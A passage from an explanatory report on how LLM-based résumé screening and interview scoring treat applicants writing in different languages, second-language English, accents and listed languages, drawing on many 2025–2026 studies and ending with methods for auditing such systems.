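Newer models do better but show similar reversals. In *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents carried out 67 office tasks in ten well-supported languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored 0.97 out of 1 on French tasks, 0.92 on English and 0.83 on Russian. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model running in OpenAI's Codex software, scored 0.69 on French and 0.96 on Russian. The tasks differ between languages, so these scores can't show which language is harder, but both models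 did the same tasks, and their French and Russian scores fell in opposite order. Scores also depended on the software running the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.76 on German tasks in Claude Code and 0.31 in another program, OpenClaw. An employer would therefore need to test the whole product, because a good result for the underlying model may not carry over.

### Whether the same content gets the same score

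Screening software usually needs a score more than an answer to a question. The best evidence on whether language affects scores comes from research on "LLM judges", which are LLMs that grade other texts. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five LLMs the same correct answers in different languages, 25 in all. The LLMs had to say whether each answer was right, or grade it from 1 to 5. A reliable judge would give the same verdict in every language. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

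κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often the verdicts in two languages agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was about 0.3.

That figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. All the answers were correct, so a good judge accepts nearly all of them in every language, and agreement by chance is already high. On one reading test, GPT-4o accepted 92% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.37. Chance agreement was 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.85, so actual agreement was 0.85 + 0.37 × 0.15 = 0.91. Switching from one language to another therefore changed the verdict about 9% of the time. If a screening system behaved the same way, about one applicant in 11 would get a different decision for the same résumé in another language.

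Consistency was particularly poor in low-resource languages. On maths problems, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English barely more often than chance (kappa 0.002). Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than grades, and asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the reading test. These models are now old. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a training method that draws on a judge's verdicts in several languages improved results in all 11 languages tested, including Haitian Creole and Quechua.

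Inconsistent scoring is arbitrary, but it doesn't necessarily favour one language. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested for a preference using a setup similar to a mixed-language applicant pool. They gave seven LLM judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. They told the judges to ignore the language of the answers. The preference for English is a judge's accuracy when the English answer is right minus its accuracy when the other answer is right. A judge that chose correctly 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second would have a preference of 30 points.

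Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, some still favoured English and others favoured the language of the question. A Khmer résumé therefore seems likely to fare worst when the vacancy is in English, as with rerankers.

One possible explanation is that LLMs favor predictable text, and English is more predictable to them than Yoruba. Zhou and colleagues found that predictability explained only part of the preference, and the unexplained part was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba. Polishing the wording of a Khmer résumé might therefore not remove the disadvantage. However, the study used exam answers, which are much shorter than résumés, and the team could afford to test GPT-5.1 with the answers in only one order. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that LLM screeners sometimes made different selections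 from the same qualifications when the order of the résumés changed.

LLM judges can also be too generous. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual and low-resource settings, describes earlier work in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Generous scoring wouldn't necessarily help Sophea, because her eight years of experience would no longer stand out if weak Khmer résumés also got high scores.

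Developers often don't check for such errors in the languages concerned. Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Results may not carry over even between related languages. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) found that LLM judges scored customer-service dialogues inconsistently across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, even though the dialogues were generated with identical settings.

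A language penalty does the most harm to applicants who score near the cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on the model. *Can AI Judge You?* compared LLMs' scores out of 100 with their own yes-or-no decisions on the same résumés. The cut-off that best reproduced those decisions ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for another. An employer who changed models but kept a cut-off of 65 could start rejecting applicants whom the new model would recommend.

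### The language of the instructions

An employer can also choose the language of the LLM's instructions. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested this choice in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, as part of a study in which four open-weight LLMs graded translations, summaries and answers from 1 to 5. The study covered 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource African languages. The table shows how the average score changed when the instructions were in the language of the text instead of English.

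| Language of the text | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +0.22 | +1.84 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| Swahili | −1.20 | +1.33 | −0.49 | −0.06 |
| Amharic | −0.29 | +1.24 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Yoruba | −2.16 | +0.76 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Average of 19 languages | −0.32 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

The texts were the same in both conditions, so the instructions alone changed Aya's average for Yoruba by more than half the scale. Gemma's increase is partly due to its unusually low scores with the basic English instructions. Native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some languages, so poor wording may explain some of the other changes.

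The best language for the instructions depended on the model. Researchers compared language models' ratings of 12,565 machine translations involving African languages with human ratings. Gemma agreed with people most closely when the instructions were in the language of the text (a correlation of 0.46). Aya did better with English instructions (0.33) than with translated ones (0.22). An employer therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked with one model will work with another.

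The language of a question can also affect how strongly a model expresses general views about hiring. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with statements about work, such as that candidates with a gap in employment perform as well as others. The models leaned the same way in every language, but the average strength of their view on employment gaps varied by up to 0.84 on a scale from −2 to 2. The models weren't scoring résumés, so this is only weak evidence that a career break might count for more in one language than in another.

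### What translation into English can repair

If LLMs score languages unevenly, an obvious remedy is to translate every résumé into English first. Keyword searches can then find "accountant", the software can compare job titles with ESCO's English names, and the recruiter can read the résumé. Most importantly, every résumé is then in the same language as the vacancy, so a bias toward that language no longer gives some candidates an advantage.

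The invented formula from the discussion of rankings, s = 0.8m + 0.2l, shows how much translation could help or hurt a candidate. Sophea's Khmer résumé had a content match, *m*, of 0.9 but no language bonus, so it scored 0.72 and ranked below a weaker English résumé at 0.76. An accurate translation would raise her score to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92. But if the translation turned "chief accountant" into "head cashier" and *m* fell to 0.6, she would score 0.68, less than without translation. In this example, translation puts her ahead of the weaker candidate only if *m* stays above 0.7.

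Mehrabi and colleagues also tested translating first. On the African translations, all four judges' scores matched human ratings less closely when the judges translated the text into English before grading it. Gemma's correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.33. But the task was to judge the quality of the African-language text, and translating it into English hides many of its faults. A recruiter cares mainly about what a résumé says, so the loss might be smaller in hiring.

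### What translation can lose

Carrino and colleagues drew up a list of translation errors for résumés and vacancies. The table pairs their categories with invented examples of what could happen to an applicant.

| Category | Errors it covers | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Wrong or inconsistent terms | The same job has two titles, so the experience looks unrelated |
| Accuracy | Mistranslation, addition, omission | A qualification disappears |
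| Linguistic | Grammar, spelling, punctuation | The applicant seems careless |
| Style | Inconsistent style, gendered forms | A job title misstates the applicant's gender |
| Locale | Formats | 3 April becomes 4 March |
| Design | Layout | Dates end up beside the wrong job |
| Custom | Invented content | The résumé lists a certificate the applicant never claimed |

Qualifications are especially hard to translate because the English word that looks most similar can be wrong. A French *baccalauréat*, for example, is a school-leaving qualification, not a bachelor's degree. Keeping the original name and adding a short explanation is safer than replacing it with an English equivalent.

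Gender can cause errors when translating into or out of English. Translating *Buchhalterin* as "accountant" removes the information that the applicant is a woman, which may be an advantage. But the Khmer pronoun គាត់ can mean "he" or "she", so software that translates a reference letter for Sophea may choose the wrong pronoun. When translating out of English, Carrino and colleagues used forms such as *el/la candidato/a* to avoid assigning a gender, though they acknowledge that real résumés seldom contain such forms.

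Some employers also judge tone. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a system for screening Japanese applications, includes a criterion that applicants shouldn't mix honorific, written and spoken styles. An English translation would hide most of these differences, which would be a loss if the job involved writing formal Japanese but probably an improvement otherwise.

Translation also leaves some cues in place, such as the Khmer listed among Sophea's languages. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) changed only the "Languages" line of otherwise identical résumés for 98 jobs with no explicit language requirement. The four LLMs it tested still treated the language groups differently.

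### How accurate current translation is

The *JobResQA* translations show how much correction résumés can need even in well-supported languages. The final round of editing involved 1,821 changes in Chinese and 2,494 to 2,776 in each of the other three languages, or about 17 to 26 per résumé. Some changes only made placeholders, verb tenses and gendered forms consistent, so these totals aren't error counts. But the reviewers also found job titles that Claude had left in English, and an untranslated title can stop a search from finding an applicant.

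After the human feedback and editing, scores on two versions of COMETKiwi, a common automatic measure of translation quality, rose by no more than 0.45 points out of 100. Correcting one job title can decide whether an applicant passes a filter, yet it barely changes the average quality of a two-page document. A high overall score therefore doesn't prove that the important fields are right.

There seems to be no direct evidence on résumés translated from low-resource languages. The large gaps in the round-trip tests described earlier probably overstate the problem for hiring. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Specialists gave LLM translations of explanatory passages by the physician Galen, who wrote in Ancient Greek, an average score of 95.2 out of 100. Rare terms helped predict where serious errors would occur.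 Ancient Greek has far more dictionaries and published translations than most languages with so little text, so translations from Khmer may not score as well. But the finding about rare terms probably applies to Khmer résumés, where a specialised title such as "payroll auditor" would be at more risk of mistranslation than "accountant".

Checking translations is difficult too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human reviewers had particular trouble with low-resource language pairs and with classifying errors in detail. In some languages and subjects, LLMs agreed with people more than people agreed with one another, but their performance varied too much for them to replace human reviewers. In hiring, reviewers may find a narrower task easier, such as confirming job titles, dates and qualifications.

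### Comparing the remedies

Employers and software companies have four main technical options, which they can combine.

| Remedy | Main cost | Typical failure | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer translates | Staff time for checking | The same mistake affects everyone who writes in a language | A bilingual reviewer with the original |
| Applicant translates | Applicant's time or money | Quality varies between applicants | The applicant, if they read English well |
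| Multilingual training | Data and engineering | Little improvement where data is missing | A developer who tests each language |
| Structured profile | Designing and checking the fields | Useful details don't fit any field | A reviewer who compares it with the original |

An employer can translate résumés cheaply, but checking the translations takes staff time. Suppose an LLM costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and each of 500 résumés takes 5,500 tokens in Khmer and 2,500 in English. Reading them would cost $2.75 and writing the translations $6.25, or $9 in total. Even if the tokeniser needed 25,000 tokens per Khmer résumé, the total would be under $20. Checking one résumé in ten, at 20 minutes each, would take nearly 17 hours. The employer needs that check because a model that mistranslates a common Khmer title will probably do so for everyone who holds it.

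Translating only some of the résumés with an LLM could also create a new bias. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier findings that LLM judges favour their own text. If the same model translated Sophea's résumé and then scored it, she might gain an unfair advantage over applicants who wrote theirs in English.

If Sophea translates her own résumé, she can correct "head cashier" before anyone else sees it. An applicant who reads little English can't do that and may have to pay a translator. The employer also can't tell whether the English is the applicant's own. The wording may then affect the score, since *Invisible Filters* (2025) found that LLMs rated Indian interview transcripts lower than British ones.

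Multilingual training improves the model itself, so neither side has to translate. Retraining already worked well for Thai and English job titles. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judge models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Their 14-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, a model about nine times its size, on multilingual tests of judging. Human reviewers often preferred its reasoning to that of other judge models, even in some very low-resource languages missing from its training data. Instructions still worked best in English.

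GPT-OSS-120B produced the example judgments for the training set, and the researchers kept only the cases it got right with both English and translated instructions. This keeps errors out of the data, but it leaves few examples in any language that the larger model handles badly. For those languages, developers would still need people to write or correct examples.

To build a structured profile, an LLM reads the original résumé and fills in English fields such as job titles, dates and skills. The best TalentCLEF systems included a step like this. Profiles are short, reduce the effect of writing style and are fairly easy to check, because a reviewer can compare each date or qualification with the original. But the LLM still has to translate the job titles, and it can leave out useful details. Nearly three-quarters of the *JobResQA* questions draw on several sections or on inference. From a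 list of titles and dates, a recruiter could work out whether Sophea has five years' experience, but perhaps not how well she has worked with clients.

The remedies work better together if the employer keeps the original résumé. The software could score both the original and the translation, ideally with different models, and send large disagreements to someone who reads the language. Fu and Liu found some support for using several models. In eight of ten comparisons, a majority vote among three open-weight judges was more consistent across languages than the least consistent of the three. Comparing the two résumé scores would miss errors that both versions share and would roughly double the cost of scoring. But if Sophea's résumé scored 82 in Khmer and 55 in English, a Khmer-speaking reviewer could probably find the mistranslated job title in a few minutes.

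## Applicants who write or speak English as a second language

Sophea can avoid mistranslated job titles and language preference by writing her résumé in English, her second language. A model that scores her résumé or interview may then give her a lower score because of how she writes or speaks. The studies of this problem used English and Japanese, which both have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of training data can't explain their findings.

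### Errors, varieties and required skills

An applicant's English can differ from a British or American competitor's because it is a second language or an established variety. Second-language English, used by someone who learned another language first, may contain mistakes that the writer would want to correct. Sophea might write "I responsible for payroll of 200 staffs", which is clear but leaves out a verb. An established variety, such as Indian English, has vocabulary and grammar that millions of people share. In India, "I passed out of college in 2018" ordinarily means "I graduated in 2018". A required language skill is the English needed to do the job.

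Some applicants who speak English as a second language also speak an established regional variety of it. An engineer in Chennai may have grown up speaking Tamil and studied in English since the age of five. If she writes that she "passed out of college", meaning that she graduated, she is using Indian English correctly, and a British recruiter who marks the phrase as a mistake is unfamiliar with the variety.

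Second-language English can be just as hard to separate from a required skill. Suppose Sophea's job includes writing a quarterly report in English for headquarters. Her managers need to understand it, and they would understand the sentence about payroll. If the report also went to investors, the firm could reasonably want more polished writing. It could then ask applicants for a short writing sample and score it separately, so that a missing verb doesn't also lower her accounting score.

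An established variety of English can also conflict with what a job requires. An Indian accountant who applies to a firm in Leeds may write that she managed a budget of "40 lakh rupees", meaning 4 million. Her British colleagues might misread that, so the firm has a reason to want "4 million". But she could quickly learn to write it that way, so it is a poor reason to reject her. Whether the law allows an employer to demand a certain level of English is a separate question.

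### Indian and British interviews

*Invisible Filters* is the most direct test of how LLMs score job seekers from different English-speaking backgrounds. The researchers recorded video interviews with 100 Indian students who reported professional fluency in English and 100 native English speakers living in the UK and Ireland. Each person answered an opening question, such as "Tell me about yourself", and four more drawn at random from a pool on subjects such as leadership and career goals. Speech-recognition software transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders.

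GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts for four traits on a scale from 1 to 5. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK transcripts. The paper's test statistics can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen UK transcript outscores a randomly chosen Indian one, counting a tie as half, so 50% would mean no difference. The last column gives the UK group's lead in points after the researchers adjusted for several features of the language.

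| Trait | UK ahead, GPT-4o | UK ahead, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.83 |

The self-promotion scores were much closer than the others, and Gemini's difference was small enough to be chance. That trait covers whether candidates mention their talents and accomplishments, so the Indian candidates apparently did this almost as much as the UK ones. They scored further below the UK candidates on how clearly they told a story and how employable they seemed.

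To find out what drove the scores, the researchers measured the variety of each speaker's vocabulary, average sentence length, readability, and the frequency of hedging words such as "maybe" and assertive ones such as "clearly". They concluded that the models may reward sophisticated words and penalise long sentences. The second half of that conclusion is doubtful because their readability formula, Flesch Reading Ease, already includes sentence length:

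Reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Sentence length had almost no net effect on predicted hireability or the other traits. For hireability, each extra word per sentence lowered the score by 0.014, but it also lowered reading ease by 1.015 points, and each point of reading ease lost raised the score by 0.016. Longer words had a larger effect. An extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers reading ease by about 8.5 points, which raises predicted hireability by 0.14. A candidate would therefore gain almost nothing by shortening every sentence, but might gain a little by using longer words, such as "remuneration" instead of "pay".

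Transcripts with a more varied vocabulary scored lower on self-promotion and storytelling. However, variety was measured as the number of different words divided by the total, and that ratio falls as a text gets longer because people repeat words. The researchers didn't adjust for length, so the result could simply mean that people who talked for longer got higher scores.

The team also tested whether names alone changed the scores. They gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight different names, which varied by gender, caste and region (northern or southern India). GPT-4o's scores showed no significant effect of caste or region. Gender had small effects on two traits, but they disappeared in a stricter comparison. Because every name was Indian, the test can't show whether GPT-4o would have scored the same transcript higher under a British name.

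### Whether the answers were equally good

Removing names and cities doesn't make the two groups' answers equally good. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK group were 30 or older. A 35-year-old has probably had more chances to lead a team or deal with a difficult customer, and can tell better stories about it. The UK group's lead was also largest in storytelling. No human recruiters rated the transcripts, so we can't tell how much of the gap a fair judge would have found.

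The researchers acknowledge these limits but still find the gap concerning, partly because they regard both groups as randomly selected job seekers. But random selection within each group wouldn't make the groups comparable with each other. The results show that these two models scored these Indian transcripts lower, but they don't separate the effect of Indian English from the effects of age, experience or what the candidates said.

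A better design changes an answer's wording but not its content. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 pairs of interview questions and answers in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*. LLMs consistently rated hedged answers lower than direct ones with equivalent content. A candidate who says "I think I could probably reduce the errors" may therefore lose to one who says "I would reduce the errors". Hedging had no significant effect in the Indian and UK transcripts, but the controlled test is better evidence because many other differences between real candidates could hide the effect of a few hedging words. A penalty for hedging affects second-language speakers more only if they hedge more often than native speakers.

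Some evidence also suggests that models respond to the variety of English itself. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes research in which LLMs associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. This could explain part of the gap in the Indian and UK interviews, but a stereotype in a model's general associations may not change its score for a particular candidate.

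### The same emails in native and non-native Japanese

*Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) separates form from content most clearly. It used Japanese emails by learners whose first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. The learners had asked for a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or declined a request. Native Japanese writers had then rewritten the emails, so each one had two versions with nearly identical content.

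Each of 1,536 native speakers read one email, with no information about its writer, and rated the writer from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. These formed three scores: fluency, status (intelligent, competent and educated) and solidarity (approachable, trustworthy and considerate). Six LLMs rated 145 pairs of emails on the same scales.

Human raters scored the non-native versions 1.11 points lower on fluency, 0.57 lower on status and 0.49 lower on solidarity. The lower fluency score is partly accurate, since learners are less fluent. The lower status and solidarity scores are harder to defend, because raters judged people less intelligent and less trustworthy based on their grammar.

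All six LLMs also scored the non-native emails lower on every measure, though mostly by less than people did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came close to the human gap on fluency (0.95) and slightly exceeded it on status (0.62), but its gap on solidarity was only about 0.22. The two smallest models had the smallest gaps. In this test, greater capability seems to have brought the models closer to human prejudice, so a more capable model isn't necessarily fairer.

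A smaller gap can still do as much harm or more in a ranking, because an applicant's rank depends on the gap relative to the spread of scores, and the LLMs' scores were more tightly bunched than the human ones. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and a gap of 0.57, while a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and a gap of 0.4. If both follow a bell curve, a native writer would outrank a non-native one 66% of the time with the human raters and 76% with the model. These spreads are invented, and an auditor would need the real ones before concluding that a model is fairer than a person.

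The LLMs gave non-native writers lower scores for competence and intelligence, but a recruiter would probably not notice this from the models' explanations. No more than 11% of their written comments mentioned such qualities, and they more often discussed grammar and fluency. The LLMs also gave different scores to learners with different first languages, which the human raters did not do to any significant extent. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models were picking up finer differences in the text, while people reacted to non-native writing as a single category.

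The study is limited evidence about hiring. Politeness matters a great deal in a Japanese email that asks for a favour, and the native writers may have improved the tone as well as the grammar. A cover letter is closer to such an email than a résumé is, because a résumé consists largely of short phrases and dates, which leave less room to improve tone or grammar.

### Accents in recorded interviews

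If Sophea reaches a recorded interview, her accent can affect the result. Some employers use software to convert speech to text. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) explains that some companies then have AI score the transcript for clarity, keywords or sentiment. If the software transcribes "accruals" as "a cruel", a search for accounting terms will miss the word, and the answer will look confused.

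*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) found that how accurately Apple's Siri and Google Assistant transcribed second-language English speakers varied with the speakers' first language. Five human experts who transcribed some of the same material showed no such bias, so the words were clear enough for a trained listener. Dedicated transcription software may do better than phone assistants, but an employer would have to test it on the accents of its own applicants.

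*Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that speech-recognition errors in subtitles lowered evaluations of both the speaker and the content. The comparison of Indian and UK interviews relied on transcripts from a basic version of OpenAI's Whisper. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts and found that most errors were in names, which they had replaced. They acknowledge that subtler errors may remain, particularly in the Indian transcripts. Whisper's errors could therefore account for some of the gap that looks like a reaction to Indian English.

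Newer models can process the recording itself, which avoids transcription but exposes them to the speaker's accent. *VIBE* (2026) tested such models on two collections of real recordings. In the first, everyone reads the same paragraph, so the words can't explain differences in the models' answers. In the second, 24 second-language speakers read a wider range of sentences. There, accent changed the models' answers most when they gave the speaker advice (an average of 8.25 on the study's measure of how far answers shifted) and least when they reviewed a candidate (an average of 1.97).

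That is mildly reassuring for hiring. A candidate review may give the model more information than a request for advice, leaving less need to guess about the speaker. But accent still had some effect, which varied by model. The models most affected by accent in one collection also tended to be the most affected in the other (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be the same order), so an employer could reduce the problem by choosing a different model.

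People have accent biases as well. The Australian National University's *Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women* describes an experiment there in which 153 listeners rated the employability of 30 voices. Women with non-Anglo accents got the lowest ratings, while Anglo women did even better than Anglo men. So replacing the software with a human interviewer would not guarantee Sophea a fairer assessment. A test for accent bias that ignored gender could also miss how poorly women with non-Anglo accents are rated.

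### Languages listed on an English résumé

A résumé in flawless English may still hint at the applicant's background, because many résumés list the languages a person speaks. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study from Singapore, tested how LLMs respond to such clues. For each of 100 real job advertisements, the researchers had an LLM write a résumé with no name or personal details. They then added a section of languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. One Chinese version listed English, Mandarin and Hokkien, and one Indian version listed English, Tamil and Hindi. The study used 4,100 résumés in total, and all versions for the same job had the same qualifications.

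With only the language line added, Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended ethnic group almost perfectly, with an F1 score of about 0.97 out of 1. Without any of the added details, its score was 0.13.

Eighteen LLMs then chose between each résumé and the version that lacked the extra section. A win for the résumé with the section counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so indifference would give an average of 0.5. In occupations that neither men nor women dominate, the Chinese versions averaged 0.65, the Caucasian ones 0.61, the Malay ones 0.59 and the Indian ones 0.58. Every group did better with the section than without it. When the models instead scored each résumé separately, Malay and Indian women were again near the bottom.

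Because hobbies and clubs could hint at useful skills, the researchers also ran the language-only test mentioned earlier. The Chinese version won most often with all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.133 for GPT-5 mini to 0.008 for a Mistral model, so an employer using the Mistral model would have little reason to worry about this cue.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of ethnicity from the usefulness of the languages listed. None of the advertisements required another language, but Mandarin may still help an employee deal with customers or suppliers in Singapore. One Malay version listed "English, Malay, Jawi", but Jawi is a script for writing Malay, so that résumé listed only two languages. A model that scored résumés higher for extra languages could produce part of the observed ranking without any ethnic bias.

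Another experiment found that knowing a language associated with an ethnic minority can help an applicant. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built software that looks for influences on an LLM's decisions that don't appear in its reasoning. To test hiring decisions, the software edited 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a software engineering vacancy to create versions that differed in one attribute. Stronger Spanish raised the share of candidates that QwQ-32B would interview by 4 percentage points, although the job didn't require Spanish and it rarely came up in the model's reasoning. Spanish appeared too often in the other six models' reasoning for the software to count it as a hidden influence.

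The team tried four languages with 200 résumés on each of four other models to see whether any foreign language would have the same effect. The table shows the change in the interview rate in percentage points.

| Model | Spanish added | Mandarin added | French added | German added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +5.0 | +5.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +4.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 | −2.5 |
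| Claude Sonnet 4 | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | 0.0 |

Arcuschin and colleagues read this as a sign that the models respond partly to ethnicity, because French and German made little difference. But they warn against relying on it, since none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In another experiment, they tested Spanish again on Gemma 3 12B, using all the résumés and three fresh sets of edits. The gains were 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points, well below the 5.0 in the table. Adding basic Microsoft Office skills raised the rate by 1.2 to 2.2 points in the same experiment. For that model at least, Spanish seems to have helped about as much as Microsoft Office, which suggests a general preference for résumés that list more skills.

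The Singapore and Spanish experiments made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Spanish experiment compared résumés with and without a language. In Singapore, Tamil and Malay speakers also tended to do better with the extra details than without them, and the disadvantage appeared only when the researchers compared one group's gain with another's. Sophea might therefore lose more by hiding her Khmer than by listing it, even if an applicant who lists Mandarin gains more. Neither experiment included Khmer, so this is only a guess.

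### Whether AI writing help removes the difference

Applicants can now ask an LLM to correct their English for free, so a penalty for second-language writing might already be disappearing. No study seems to have tested this directly in hiring, but the Japanese study comes close. Native speakers rewrote the learners' own emails, which raised the writers' status scores by 0.57 points with human raters and 0.62 with GPT-5.4. An LLM that writes fluent Japanese or English could probably achieve much of the same improvement.

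In one hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues, making an applicant appear more proficient in English raised the interview rate by 21.5 percentage points, about five times the effect of Spanish on QwQ-32B. The model openly cited English proficiency in 79% of its responses. The researchers' example from a similar test on loan applications compares flawless text with text full of grammatical errors, so the effect would probably be smaller for someone like Sophea, who makes only occasional mistakes.

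Still, correcting the grammar may not remove every difference. The UK group's lead in the interview study persisted after the researchers controlled for sentence length, readability and the other measured features. Better wording wouldn't close that gap if it came from experience or from what people chose to talk about. A writing tool also can't change Sophea's accent in a recorded interview, and the contrast between polished writing and hesitant speech might count against her.

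AI help can remove the difference for speakers of an established variety of English by replacing the features of that variety. *Invisible Filters* cites an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in which AI suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style and lose some cultural nuance. The engineer from Chennai might get a higher score by replacing "passed out of college", even though the phrase wasn't wrong. The scoring model's fault would still affect applicants who didn't use such a tool.

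Orita and colleagues leave open what happens when the model that judges a text belongs to the same family as the one that polished it. LLM judges tend to favour their own writing, so two applicants with equal English and experience could get different scores because they used different chatbots.

AI help makes written English weaker evidence of an applicant's own ability. If the job requires good writing, the employer would learn more from a short supervised exercise based on the actual work. If it doesn't, the employer has little reason to score the prose and could score structured profiles instead, so that applicants don't need a chatbot to compete.

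## Testing whether a screening system treats résumé languages equally

An employer who switches to structured profiles, translation or a different model still has to test the whole screening system on applicants whose suitability is already known to find out whether the change helps applicants like Sophea. No published audit appears to have done this for résumé language, but researchers have tested how names, gender and layout affect screening, and their methods supply most of what a language test would need.

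### Lower accuracy, a penalty and a lower selection rate

Lower accuracy, a systematic penalty and a lower selection rate can each occur without the others. To see how, think of an applicant's score as a sum:

score = suitability + language effect + résumé error + run error

Suitability is the score a perfect system would give. The language effect is a shift in score that applies to every résumé in a language, so a systematic penalty for Khmer is a negative language effect. The résumé error is the system's misjudgement of one résumé, such as a missed job title, and it recurs whenever the system scores that résumé. The run error changes each time the résumé is scored. Both errors average zero across all the résumés in a language, and lower accuracy in Khmer means they tend to be larger for Khmer résumés. The selection rate is the share of applicants who reach the shortlist. A low rate for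 Khmer résumés could come from a penalty, larger errors or less suitable applicants.

Larger scoring errors can keep qualified applicants out even when the software doesn't score their language lower on average. In this example, ten strong applicants (suitability 80) and ten weaker ones (suitability 60) apply in each language. The software is off by 5 points on English résumés and by 15 on Khmer ones, and in every group it scores half the applicants too high and half too low. Strong applicants then score 85 or 75 in English and 95 or 65 in Khmer, while weaker ones score 65 or 55 in English and 75 or 45 in Khmer. The table shows who gets in.

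| Places on the shortlist | Strong, English | Weaker, English | Strong, Khmer | Weaker, Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

With 30 places, no strong applicant misses out. With 20 places, there is exactly enough room for the strong applicants, but five of the ten strong Khmer applicants lose their places to weaker ones. Average scores and overall selection rates are still the same in both languages, with ten out of 20 applicants selected in each, so an employer who checked only those figures would find nothing wrong. Comparing qualified applicants in one language with qualified applicants in the other reveals the problem. With ten places, there isn't room for all the strong applicants anyway, and the large errors raise the scores of as many Khmer résumés as they lower.

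### How much scores change when the language doesn't

Some commercial products give identical CVs scores that differ enough to decide who gets an interview. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026). It created ten identical listings for a technologist and ten candidates with the same CV, and had each candidate apply to a different listing. It then had all ten apply to a single listing, and repeated both tests for a legal officer. Identical CVs received different scores on both platforms, and on Talenteria the difference could separate an interview from a rejection. The tests took place in January and February 2026, so the products may have changed since. Privacy International didn't vary the language of the CVs, but an auditor who submitted one CV in English and one in Khmer could easily have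 blamed language for a gap that also appears between identical CVs.

Rankings can also shift after edits that wouldn't matter to a recruiter. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ranked résumés against 154 job postings with four embedding models, then edited the top five and counted how many dropped out. Changing a first name to one associated with another gender or race removed a résumé from the top five 46% of the time on average. Swapping one name for another from the same group had almost as large an effect, so the 46% figure is not by itself evidence of discrimination. With the model mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top-five résumés.

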